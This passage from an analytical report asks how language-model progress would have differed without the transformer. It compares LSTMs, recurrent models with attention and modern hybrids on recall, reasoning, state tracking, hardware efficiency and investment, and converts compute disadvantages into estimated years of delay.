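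Exact matching seems to be the ability other designs lack most. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) trained networks to infer the rules of small artificial languages from sample strings. Transformers succeeded by using heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one. Adding such heads to other designs improved their performance on both the artificial languages and ordinary text. Adding them to a transformer lowered its perplexity on ordinary text by 6.7%, the largest gain of any design, so even a standard transformer does not learn this kind of matching as well as it could.

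For version (b), it matters most that an induction head needs little attention. Its early step only passes information from one token to the next, which a recurrent layer or a short convolution does anyway, so one attention layer above an LSTM could do the searching. The 2017 language model of Daniluk and colleagues had nearly all the parts, including separate keys and values, but it could attend to only the previous 15 words. With a window of a thousand tokens and far more training, such a network would probably have developed in-context learning. Nobody has tested an LSTM with attention at the scale of GPT-3, so this is an inference from the mechanism and from small models.

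### Long reasoning and the cost of generating text

Since late 2024, much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from using reinforcement learning to train them to write out long chains of reasoning. This may favor the transformer, which can look back at every step it has written, but it also increases the computation spent on generating text, and recurrent models need less computation for that.

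To produce each new token, a transformer reads the stored keys and values of every earlier token, while a recurrent layer reads only its fixed-size state. Reading less data also helps in training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts at each problem.

In *M1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built an early reasoning model that was mostly recurrent. It has 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, of which 6 use attention and 22 use Mamba. They converted one of Meta's Llama transformers into this hybrid, then trained it on mathematics data that included solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They finished with 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

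The scores below are percentages on mathematics tests. R1-Qwen is a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. In the last column, M1 answers each question 32 times and gives its most common answer.

| Test | R1-Qwen | M1 | M1, most common of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 23.5 | 22.0 | 30.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 45.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 81.7 | 89.5 |
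| OlympiadBench | 43.3 | 43.6 | – |
| AMC 2023 | 62.9 | 56.0 | – |

M1 scored lower than R1-Qwen on four of the five tests despite having twice the parameters, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching R1-Qwen. R1-Qwen had a large head start, because its base model had trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics. Turning Llama into M1 took fewer than 50 billion tokens in total. The experiment is stronger evidence that a hybrid can reason at length than that it can reason as well as a transformer.

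The gain in speed is clearer. When serving many requests at once, M1 generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of the same size. A laboratory can use the time saved for extra attempts, and the last column shows how much these can help. Given the same amount of time, M1 was more accurate than the R1-style transformers it was compared with.

Because M1 began as a transformer, hybrids trained from scratch are better evidence of how far models would have come without one. *Kimi Linear* reported that its hybrid improved faster under reinforcement learning than a matched transformer, and *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Nemotron Nano 2 and Falcon-H1R among recent open reasoning models with hybrid designs. Long reasoning therefore doesn't require a backbone made only of attention.

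None of these models is purely recurrent. The proofs by Wen and colleagues suggest that a purely recurrent model would struggle with long chains of reasoning, because it would need to refer back to earlier steps but would gradually lose the exact form of an equation it had derived 10,000 tokens earlier. It could copy important results forward every so often, but it would have to predict which ones it was going to need.

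### Following a changing state

On some tasks, recurrent models have an advantage in accuracy as well as compute. Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps them many times, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits of memory are enough to store the current one. An LSTM can hold that arrangement in its state and update it after every swap, however many there are.

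A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and no layer feeds its result back into an earlier one. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes it, the representation of the current state moves to deeper layers as the text goes on, until no layers remain. A transformer can take shortcuts on some problems. For example, it can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once, because their order doesn't matter. No comparable shortcut is known for tracking shuffled cups, where the result depends on the order of the moves.

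Complexity theory makes this precise with two classes of problem. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can count. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains those solvable by circuits of simple gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers that answer immediately fall within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, while the cup problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) therefore notes that these transformers cannot solve such problems in general unless $\mathsf{TC}^0=\mathsf{NC}^1$, which most theorists doubt. Mishra and colleagues point out that following the moves of a chess game or evaluating a program can be at least as hard.

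Linear recurrences do not all share the LSTM's advantage. If the multiplier $a_t$ always lies between 0 and 1, as in the simplest kind, the network cannot reliably tell odd from even. With a multiplier of −1, it can:

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1},\qquad a_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the token is 1}\\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{if the token is 0}\end{cases}$$

Starting from $h_0=1$, the sign of $h_t$ flips at every 1, so a negative value means an odd number of 1s so far. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* summarizes related proofs. Counting in threes requires entries of the state to interact. Products of DeltaNet's updates can recognize any pattern that a finite-state machine can. The original Mamba keeps its entries separate, so it cannot solve the cup problem either. Versions of Gated DeltaNet that allow negative multipliers can solve it, and *Olmo Hybrid* reports that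 such networks clearly beat transformers in tests that shuffle five objects.

Nonlinear networks such as the LSTM can represent still more computations. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) gives the example of following links through a graph where each point has only one outgoing link. But under standard assumptions, nonlinear networks take longer to run in parallel, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and this slows training. It is still unknown whether the extra ability justifies the slower training in practice.

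Jelassi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that suggests the LSTM's advantage has practical effects. A model had to keep track of a single bit that the text occasionally overwrote. LSTMs easily handled sequences unlike those in training, but transformers did not. Without transformers, models might have made fewer mistakes of this sort, such as losing track of who is holding an object late in a story.

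The effect on ordinary language seems small, though. When the Allen Institute's team removed the feature that lets Gated DeltaNet track such states, the hybrid's results hardly changed. Transformers can also work around the problem by writing down the state after each step. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes out enough steps can reproduce the answer of any recurrent network of fixed size. This takes more tokens, but reasoning models already write many. The LSTM's advantage is therefore that it can track a state without writing anything down.

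### What each counterfactual would have kept

The table gives a judgment for each ability under the three versions of the counterfactual. Version (c) covers later linear recurrences, alone or with a few attention layers.

| Ability | (a) LSTM without attention | (b) Older backbone with attention | (c) Later recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or finding exact details in a long text | Likely lost | Likely kept | Kept with some attention, weaker without |
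| Learning a new task from examples in the prompt | Unreliable | Likely kept | Likely kept |
| Reasoning in long written chains | Limited by the state | Likely kept | Kept with some attention |
| Tracking a changing state without written steps | Possibly better | Possibly better with an LSTM | Possibly better, depending on the recurrence |
| Generating long texts cheaply | Better | Better if few layers use attention | Better |

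Among the most important entries, the one for in-context learning in version (b) is the least certain. It is based on the small amount of attention that an induction head needs, on convolutional models that recovered their recall with three attention layers, and on modern hybrids. None of this evidence comes from a 2017-style LSTM with billions of parameters. A convolutional backbone would probably have depended on its attention layers even more than an LSTM would, because fixed filters are poor at recall, and it would have lacked the LSTM's ability to track a state.

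In version (a), the losses would have been serious but uneven. A model could still have written fluent text, answered questions from general knowledge, translated, and classified documents. It would have done badly at editing a long contract, using a variable defined several pages earlier in a program, or following an unfamiliar format from two examples. Engineers could have avoided some of these failures by putting the question first, splitting documents into short pieces, or attaching a search tool. Each remedy requires someone to anticipate what the model will need to remember, which attention makes unnecessary.

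## Whether computing power would have grown as fast

So far, this report has compared LSTMs and transformers trained with the same number of operations. But laboratories pay for chips and electricity, and an LSTM performs fewer useful operations on the same chips. This would probably have reduced the compute available to recurrent language models by a factor of two to four. Weaker results might also have attracted less money. That effect is harder to estimate and could have mattered much more.

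### Why LSTM training leaves chips idle

A GPU reaches full speed only when it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads from memory. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, give a formula for this. When a layer multiplies $b$ vectors by a square matrix of width $h$, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic is

$$\frac{bh}{2h+4b}$$

The chip in this example could do about 17 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory. With a width of 4,096 and a single vector, the formula gives half an operation per byte, so the chip would run at about 3% of its peak speed. With 128 vectors, the formula gives 60 operations per byte, and memory no longer limits the chip's speed.

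In a transformer, one training text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 vectors at once. An LSTM's recurrent matrices take the tokens one by one, so $b$ is the number of separate texts in the batch. Even the LSTM step for a single token includes at least three operations that must run in order, according to *Time-Based Roofline for Deep Learning Performance Analysis* (2020).

Training an LSTM on more texts at once can use more of a GPU's power. *Single stream parallelization of generalized LSTM-like RNNs on a GPU* (2015) reports that GPU use rose as the number of parallel streams grew or the layers got wider. However, training has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, and *Echo* (2018) identifies the memory they take up as a main reason for the LSTM's inefficiency, since it limits the batch size. *Echo* saves memory by discarding results that take little computation and recomputing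 them when they are needed.

Better software also helped. *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (2016) describes changes to NVIDIA's standard library that brought common recurrent networks close to the maximum throughput. It also notes that new GPUs were becoming harder to use at full capacity.

In *TBD*, Zhu, Akrout and colleagues (2018) measured how well eight kinds of model used GPUs during training. With large batches, most models without recurrence kept the GPU busy around 95% of the time or more. LSTM translation systems stayed well below that even with the largest batch that fit in memory, but a transformer doing the same task did not. Raising the LSTM's batch size from 64 to 128 made training 25% faster, and speed was still rising when memory ran out. Overall, GPU utilization was two to three times lower for recurrent networks than for most other models.

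Google's 2018 comparison of the LSTM-based RNMT+ with the transformer gives a fairer estimate for version (b), because one team tuned both systems. The big transformer performed nearly 1.9 times as many operations per second on each GPU, calculated by multiplying operations per example by examples per second. Careful engineering could therefore keep the LSTM's hardware disadvantage to about a factor of two, at least on single sentences and a few dozen GPUs.

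### How far LSTMs were scaled

Jozefowicz and colleagues found that their best LSTMs were the largest they could fit into a GPU's memory. Their record-setting model reached a perplexity of 35 after 5 days and 32.5 after 10 days, but took three weeks to reach 30.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, January 2017) showed how to make LSTM models much larger without enlarging the recurrent part. The method places a mixture of experts, with up to 137 billion parameters in total, between two LSTM layers. Once the first LSTM layer has finished a stretch of text, the experts can process all its tokens together, so they avoid the step-by-step bottleneck. A version with 4.3 billion parameters slightly outperformed the best earlier LSTM after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation per word. On GPUs with a peak of about 4.3 trillion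 operations a second, a version with larger layers ran at 1.56 trillion per GPU, compared with 1.09 trillion for the plain LSTM.

OpenAI was also scaling up LSTM language models before the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. A single unit in the network turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier using the network's state set a record on a standard sentiment test. Training took a million updates, each on stretches of 256 bytes, so the network had to process 256 million steps one after another, at about 100 a second. By a rough count, training ran at a sixth of the GPUs' peak speed.

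In the paper, Radford and colleagues also report a "capacity ceiling", meaning that accuracy on restaurant and business reviews barely improved as they trained the classifier on more labeled examples. The language model stayed the same size, so the ceiling isn't evidence that LSTMs had stopped scaling. They suggest that the model had learned too little about anything except products and gave too much weight to the last few sentences.

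By far the largest of these LSTMs played the video game Dota 2 as part of OpenAI Five. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the system used one LSTM for each of the five characters on its team. It beat the world champions after ten months of training.

| LSTM | Hardware and training time | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's billion-word model, 2016 | 32 GPUs, 3 weeks | $6\times10^{19}$ |
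| Google's largest-budget mixture of experts on the same text, 2017 | 32 GPUs, 47 hours | $8\times10^{18}$ |
| OpenAI's review model, 2017 | 4 GPUs, 1 month | $2\times10^{19}$ |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 180 days of training | $7\times10^{22}$ |

The Google figures are GPU time multiplied by the speeds that Shazeer and colleagues measured. The figure for the review model uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The last figure converts the 770 petaflop/s-days reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That is more than a fifth of GPT-3's compute, so a laboratory was willing and able to use that much compute to train an LSTM.

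OpenAI Five could train on short windows, an advantage that a language model would lack. It trained on batches of 1 to 3 million time steps, cut into windows of 16, so the GPUs had at least 60,000 windows to process in parallel. Each window covered only 2.1 seconds of the game. A language model would have needed longer windows, which require more sequential steps and more memory for each text.

In 2019, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu projected the training of a much larger language model, an LSTM with 23.8 billion parameters, on 77 billion words. Spreading each batch over 512 processors would use 38% of their peak speed, but the model needed about 114 gigabytes of memory and each processor had 32. Splitting the model's layers among four times as many processors would solve most of the memory problem but cut their speed to 14.5% of peak. One pass through the data would then take about a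 week and $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. At the same speed, a run as large as GPT-3's would have taken about two years.

Nobody carried out this plan, and the projection is probably pessimistic for later hardware. Chips with more memory would have reduced the need to split models, and Hestness and colleagues expected better ways of splitting them to recover some of the lost speed. They also warned that chip designers were adding arithmetic faster than memory, which suits convolutional networks better than recurrent ones. If LSTMs had remained the main language models, chip designers would have had more reason to change that balance.

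Idle chips would have reduced the compute available to LSTMs by a moderate factor. Researchers could have avoided this by switching to convolutional networks, the QRNN or the SRU, which perform most of their computations in parallel, and the lost compute would have given laboratories a strong reason to do so.

### Whether investors would have kept paying

A constant threefold hardware penalty divides each year's computing power by three, so it does not slow growth, but lower investment could. If computing power had grown 3-fold a year instead of the 4.2-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume, laboratories would have had 7.5 times less of it after six years.

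In 2021, people on an online forum debated whether investment would have continued. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers was too small to count as a sudden break in progress. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on scaling, disagreed.

Gwern pointed to the LSTM curves of Kaplan and colleagues, which level off, and said that practically nobody had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters. Without transformers, Gwern argued, OpenAI would have spent perhaps $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and found it disappointing, possibly no better than the real GPT-2 of 2019. OpenAI would not have paid for a larger one, other companies would have had no success to copy, and language modeling would have settled down as a mature technology with small models. Gwern thought the lack of any outstanding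 recurrent network since 2017 already showed this.

Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual, since it depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have worked. He also asked which counterfactual Gwern had in mind, because LSTMs with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared. He agreed that transformers were important but thought Gwern's account was a bad guess, and offered to bet on related questions.

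The two were partly talking about different versions of the counterfactual. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a plain LSTM with GPT-3's compute would match a transformer trained with about $6\times10^{20}$ FLOP. GPT-2 probably took somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so Gwern's guess is reasonable for version (a). In version (b), the early translation results suggest about a tenfold gap, which would put the recurrent GPT-3 level with a transformer trained with $3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, well past GPT-2. Gwern applied the exponents from Amazon's speech models at GPT-3's scale and calculated only about a sixfold advantage for the transformer, but considered this a lower bound because the speech models were already close to their floor.

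Investors in that world would never have seen the real GPT-3, so a recurrent GPT-3 would have disappointed them only if it fell short of their expectations. Before the transformer, Shazeer and colleagues had already stated the goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. At Baidu, Hestness and colleagues projected from measurements on smaller LSTMs that the 23.8-billion-parameter model would lower loss from 3.37 to 2.48, or perplexity from 29 to 12. This forecast may be too optimistic, because it extends a power law over a hundredfold increase in data and doesn't account for any floor on the loss. Still, it gave a company a reason to pay for the next model even without transformers.

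Gwern had a stronger argument about usefulness. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 review of the wider debate, quotes Gwern's remark that a model with one score on a language modeling test may be useful while a model with a slightly worse score is a toy. Investors pay for what models can do, so a modest gap in loss could have delayed the first product worth paying for by much more than the gap suggests. This is a real risk in version (a), because LSTMs without attention are weak at in-context learning. Christiano answered that measures such as revenue and the number of jobs done by AI should also change gradually.

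Gwern also describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, which stalls unless somebody finds the next curve. Christiano, by contrast, expects companies to find large improvements quickly when many people are looking for them. The history of image generation supports Gwern's view. In another comment, Gwern notes that researchers abandoned generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, for three or four years because they seemed unstable, although they worked well when somebody finally scaled them up. Gwern also says in that comment that transformers are basically better-optimized recurrent networks. Gwern's pessimism about a world without transformers therefore seems to be as much about what people would have paid to try as about what recurrent networks could do.

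Later evidence favors Christiano on what recurrent networks could do. Modern recurrent networks match transformers on loss, and hybrids that are mostly recurrent perform near the frontier. The best recurrent networks of 2021 were a poor guide to what was possible. The fitted slopes for plain LSTMs support Gwern, but only for version (a).

The evidence on investment is weaker and favors Gwern somewhat more. The successful recurrent models came after transformers had already attracted large budgets, so nobody has shown that recurrent models alone could have attracted the same money. But OpenAI Five and the plans at Google and Baidu make a complete halt unlikely in version (b). Slower growth seems more likely, especially in the years before a language model became a successful product. In version (a), a halt of several years is plausible.

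### How long the transformer could have stayed undiscovered

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, it also becomes easier to notice as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues from this that the transformer could not have remained undiscovered for very long. A new design usually has to beat an older one that researchers have spent years tuning, so at small scale a clumsy first attempt may lose even if the idea is good. Forethought suggests that at the scale of 2026, even a terrible implementation of the transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one.

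The curves from Gundlach and colleagues show how quickly this could happen. If a transformer wasted nine tenths of its training compute, a plain LSTM would match it at $10^{15}$ FLOP with less than a third of the compute. The LSTM would need nearly three times as much compute as the transformer at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and more than 50 times as much at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

This argument affects only how long a world without transformers could plausibly last. It is strongest in version (a), where the gap widens quickly. The transformer's advantage would have been visible there even if funding had halted, because the largest language-model runs of 2017 already used more than $10^{19}$ FLOP. In version (b), LSTMs with attention came close to transformers at the sizes anyone tested, so a carelessly tuned transformer could easily have looked worse than a carefully tuned LSTM with attention. In version (c),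 the slopes are nearly equal, so growing compute would have revealed little.

Someone would also have had to try the design, however large its advantage, and language modelers had gone decades without using the matrix memory. The transformer was easier to discover by chance, because self-attention was already in use and many university groups could have afforded to train the smaller of the two original models.

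## From compute multiples to years of delay

Laboratories have increased their training compute by a fairly steady factor each year, so a disadvantage in compute translates into a wait. Suppose that models without the transformer need $k$ times as much compute to reach a given loss, and that training compute grows $g$-fold a year. The delay $\tau$ is the time compute takes to grow by a factor of $k$:

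$$g^{\tau}=k,\qquad \tau=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a fivefold disadvantage delays progress by about 1.1 years and a tenfold one by about 1.6. A hundredfold disadvantage means a delay of 3.3 years, twice that of a tenfold one. The delays from separate disadvantages add up because the disadvantages multiply. For example, hardware that runs recurrent networks at half speed adds about half a year to any other delay.

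In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the rate of 4.1 from notable AI models of all kinds released since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for language models alone grew much faster, about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. For the largest language models since then, the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives fivefold growth a year. Using 5 instead of 4.1 makes little difference, since a tenfold disadvantage still means a delay of 1.4 years.

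### GPT-3 with a plain LSTM

The formula assumes that $k$ stays the same as compute grows. If the older design has a shallower scaling curve, $k$ grows too, and there are two different multiples to choose from. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models show the difference. With training compute $C$ in FLOP, the excess losses are

$$\text{2017-style transformer: } 74.9\,C^{-0.089}\qquad\qquad \text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

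At GPT-3's compute of about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, these give 0.61 for the transformer and 1.06 for the LSTM. A transformer could match the LSTM's result with $6\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about 500 times less. To match the transformer's result, the LSTM would need $1.2\times10^{27}$ FLOP, about 4,000 times more. If compute grows 4.1-fold per year, a 500-fold difference corresponds to 4.4 years and a 4,000-fold difference to 5.9 years.

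The second figure is the delay, which is how long the LSTM would have needed to reach the transformer's 2020 level. At the rate transformers improve, closing that gap would have taken 4.4 years, but the LSTM would have needed longer because it improves more slowly. Similarly, a runner who takes eight minutes per mile needs eight minutes to reach a point one mile ahead, even if the leader ran that mile in six.

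This is a new calculation from rounded coefficients, and Gundlach and colleagues do not report it. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller budget and for Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Transformer's training compute | Compute saved by a transformer that matches the LSTM | Years behind | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer | Delay in years |
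|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 120-fold | 3.4 | 600-fold | 4.5 |
| $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP (GPT-3) | 500-fold | 4.4 | 4,000-fold | 5.9 |
| $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP (GPT-4) | 1,400-fold | 5.2 | 16,000-fold | 6.8 |

The delay grows because the compute an LSTM needs is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power $0.089/0.067\approx1.33$. If compute grows by the same constant factor each year with either architecture, progress that takes three years with transformers takes four with LSTMs, so each year of transformer progress adds about four months to the delay. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and the plain LSTM would have reached its level around the spring of 2026. It would have reached the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, around the start of 2030.

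### How much the six years can move

The largest LSTM in these experiments had 20.5 million parameters and took roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP to train. An LSTM would need ten billion times that much compute to match a transformer trained with GPT-3's compute, so the six-year estimate depends on a very long extrapolation.

Statistical error in the fit is a small part of the uncertainty in the delay. The 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, which moves the delay by about two thirds of a year if the coefficient stays at 39.7. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the choice of training settings, the assumed floor and the data.

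They get their range of 485 to 35,860 for total progress by 2023 by changing the gap between the LSTM's and the modern transformer's exponents by a quarter in each direction, while holding the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Without that fixed point, changing the exponent also changes the predicted losses of the small models they trained, and the range widens to between 17 and 2.16 million.

Applying the same test to the GPT-3 example, with the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, gives an LSTM exponent between 0.0615 and 0.0725. The compute multiple then ranges from about 570 to 39,000, but the delay ranges only from 4.5 to 7.5 years because it depends on the logarithm of the multiple.

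If the LSTM's curve instead ran parallel to the transformer's from $10^{16}$ FLOP onward, the compute multiple would stay near 7 and the delay would be 1.4 years. The difference in slope therefore accounts for about three quarters of the six-year delay, and it is the least certain part of the evidence.

The real GPT-3 was also easier to match than the fitted curve suggests, because it was trained on too little data for its size. It had 175 billion parameters and, judging by its compute, about 300 billion training tokens. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for balancing size against data, a well-balanced transformer would have needed only about a third of the compute to match it. A well-balanced LSTM would have matched it after about 4.8 years. That is still a long delay, but LSTM builders could have narrowed the 2020 gap by balancing size and data better than GPT-3 did.

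### Recurrent models with attention

In version (b), researchers keep attention, and the measured disadvantages are much smaller. The translation table in the original transformer paper suggests that a transformer needed 10 to 16 times less compute than single recurrent or convolutional models with attention. If that multiple held at larger scales, the delay would be 1.6 to 2.0 years.

Some results suggest a shorter delay. Google's RNMT+, an LSTM system with attention, beat the big transformer in 2018 with slightly fewer training operations. The recurrent SRU++, which also used attention, matched transformers on language modeling in 2021. These results put $k$ at about 1, so at equal compute the delay would be about zero once researchers had such models. But RNMT+ ran at roughly half the speed per GPU, which would add half a year if laboratories had the same number of chips.

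The delay in version (b) could also be longer, because nobody has measured the scaling exponent of a large LSTM language model with attention. Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments are a rough substitute, although their LSTMs had no attention. With their exponents, a tenfold disadvantage at $10^{19}$ FLOP would grow to about 64-fold at GPT-3's compute, and the delay would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 years. One to two years seems the most reasonable estimate for version (b), and three years is plausible.

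### Waiting for a better recurrence

For modern recurrent networks, the compute multiple is close to 1. Apple's 7-billion-parameter simplified LSTM might have needed 1.7 times as much compute as a well-tuned transformer, which is less than five months of growth in training compute. Hybrids with a few attention layers needed somewhat less compute than transformers. A world that already had these designs would hardly have been behind on loss.

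The delay in version (c) therefore depends on when researchers find competitive recurrences, which the formula cannot predict. Their arrival would still limit the delay. Suppose laboratories kept increasing compute while they used weaker models, and the first competitive recurrence arrived when Mamba did, at the end of 2023. By then the laboratories would have had far more compute than GPT-3 required, so they could have reached its level almost at once. The delay would have been at most about three and a half years, however badly the older networks scaled.

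For GPT-4's level the limit would be about nine months, so the delay shrinks over time in this version but grows in version (a). Both limits leave out the time needed to develop a large model with the new design. The date could be too early or too late.

### Slower growth in compute

Most growth in training compute comes from higher spending. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys has risen only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If disappointing results had led developers to freeze their budgets, compute would have grown only about 1.49-fold a year. A tenfold compute disadvantage would then have taken 5.8 years to overcome, and the plain LSTM's 4,000-fold disadvantage about 21.

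A less extreme case is growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. A laboratory that always used the same share of new chips would grow its compute at about this rate. Making up a tenfold difference in compute would then take 2.5 years, and a 4,000-fold difference about nine. This rate is only a stand-in for growth without the transformer, since the demand for chips comes partly from the success of language models.

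These figures assume that the slowdown begins after the world without transformers has GPT-3's compute. An earlier slowdown costs more. If the real world's compute grew $g$-fold a year for $T$ years before a milestone, and the other world's grew only $h$-fold from the same starting point, the delay is

$$\tau=\frac{\ln k}{\ln h}+T\left(\frac{\ln g}{\ln h}-1\right)$$

The second term remains even if the older design is just as good, with $k=1$. It could be large, because the compute used for language models grew so quickly in the three years between the transformer and GPT-3. If it had grown 4.1-fold a year instead of 9.5-fold, it would have been about 12 times lower by mid-2020. That alone would be a delay of 1.8 years, and a tenfold disadvantage in design would bring the total to 3.4 years.

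A separate limit, on the length of training runs, may affect long delays. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Laboratories would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. The plain LSTM would still have been several years short of GPT-4's level, so slower compute growth from then on would lengthen its delay further.

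### Other meanings of "two years"

Epoch AI credits the transformer with "almost two years of algorithmic progress", a figure that doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. The delay from not having the transformer does. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes 1.6 years to make up for the transformer's 9.6-fold gain. The two figures happen to be close, but slower compute growth would have lengthened the delay without changing Epoch AI's figure. By Epoch AI's measure, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data equals 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress.

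The size of a "year of algorithmic progress" also depends on what researchers compare new models with. On the curves from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency advantage of modern transformers grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but the same sequence of models shows no yearly growth when the baseline is ordinary modern transformers.

Improvements in method do belong in a fuller calculation of the delay, because some of them would have continued without the transformer. If they save a factor of $m$ in compute each year, they help the other world catch up:

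$$\tau=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g+\ln m}$$

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. If recurrent models made gains of that size, a tenfold compute disadvantage would mean a delay of 1.4 years instead of 1.6, and the plain LSTM's delay would be 5.0 years instead of 5.9.

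Better data could add to this. Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2's scores seven years later for about $73 instead of $43,000, a 600-fold saving. A rough guess at the breakdown is 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the hardware. The gains from data and algorithms together come to 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. If recurrent models had gained as much, a tenfold disadvantage would have delayed them by 1.2 years. Some of the algorithmic gains were specific to transformers, but cleaner text would have helped any design.

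### Published guesses

The main studies of algorithmic progress give compute multiples but don't forecast a delay. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the 10- to 50-fold gain that Josephson quotes is equivalent to 1.6 to 2.8 years of growth, and the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2017 is equivalent to 3.1 years. Forethought argues that the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for very long as compute grew, but gives no number of years.

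The 2021 forum debate produced the widest range of estimates. Gwern imagined researchers concluding that larger recurrent networks would need new ideas or more compute than they would have for decades. Christiano read the original translation results as a 10-fold compute gain for French and a 100-fold gain for German, equivalent to 1.6 and 3.3 years of delay, though the German figure is hard to justify from the table.

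Gwern's estimate of decades is arithmetically possible, but only if the shallow slope held over ten orders of magnitude, researchers left out attention, and spending stopped growing. Under those conditions, a plain LSTM would have taken about 21 years to reach GPT-3's level. Even modest growth in spending would cut that to about nine years.

### Delays by version

The table gives the delay in reaching the loss of a 2017-style transformer trained with GPT-3's compute. The slower case assumes that growth falls to 2.5-fold only after 2020. No row accounts for idle hardware or further improvements in method.

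| Version | Assumption that drives the result | Compute multiple | Delay at 4.1-fold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) LSTM without attention | Slopes from small models hold at every scale | 4,000 | 5.9 years | 9.0 years |
| (a) LSTM without attention | Curves run parallel from $10^{16}$ FLOP | 7 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| (b) Older backbone with attention | Ties on small benchmarks hold at scale | 1 | None | None |
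| (b) Older backbone with attention | Gap in translation stays constant | 10–16 | 1.6–2.0 years | 2.5–3.0 years |
| (b) Older backbone with attention | Gap widens as it did in speech | 64 | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| (c) Later recurrences | Researchers have them by 2020 | 1–1.7 | 0–0.4 years | 0–0.6 years |
| (c) Later recurrences | They arrive at the end of 2023 | About 1 on arrival | Up to 3.5 years | Up to 3.5 years |

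These delays apply to average loss, and more compute does not always produce a particular ability. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, a convolutional model without attention used roughly 100 times as much compute as a small transformer and was still worse at recalling names from earlier in the text. By the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute takes 3.3 years, but that would not have been enough to match the transformer's recall. Without attention, exact recall over long texts might have required a new design, however much compute was available.
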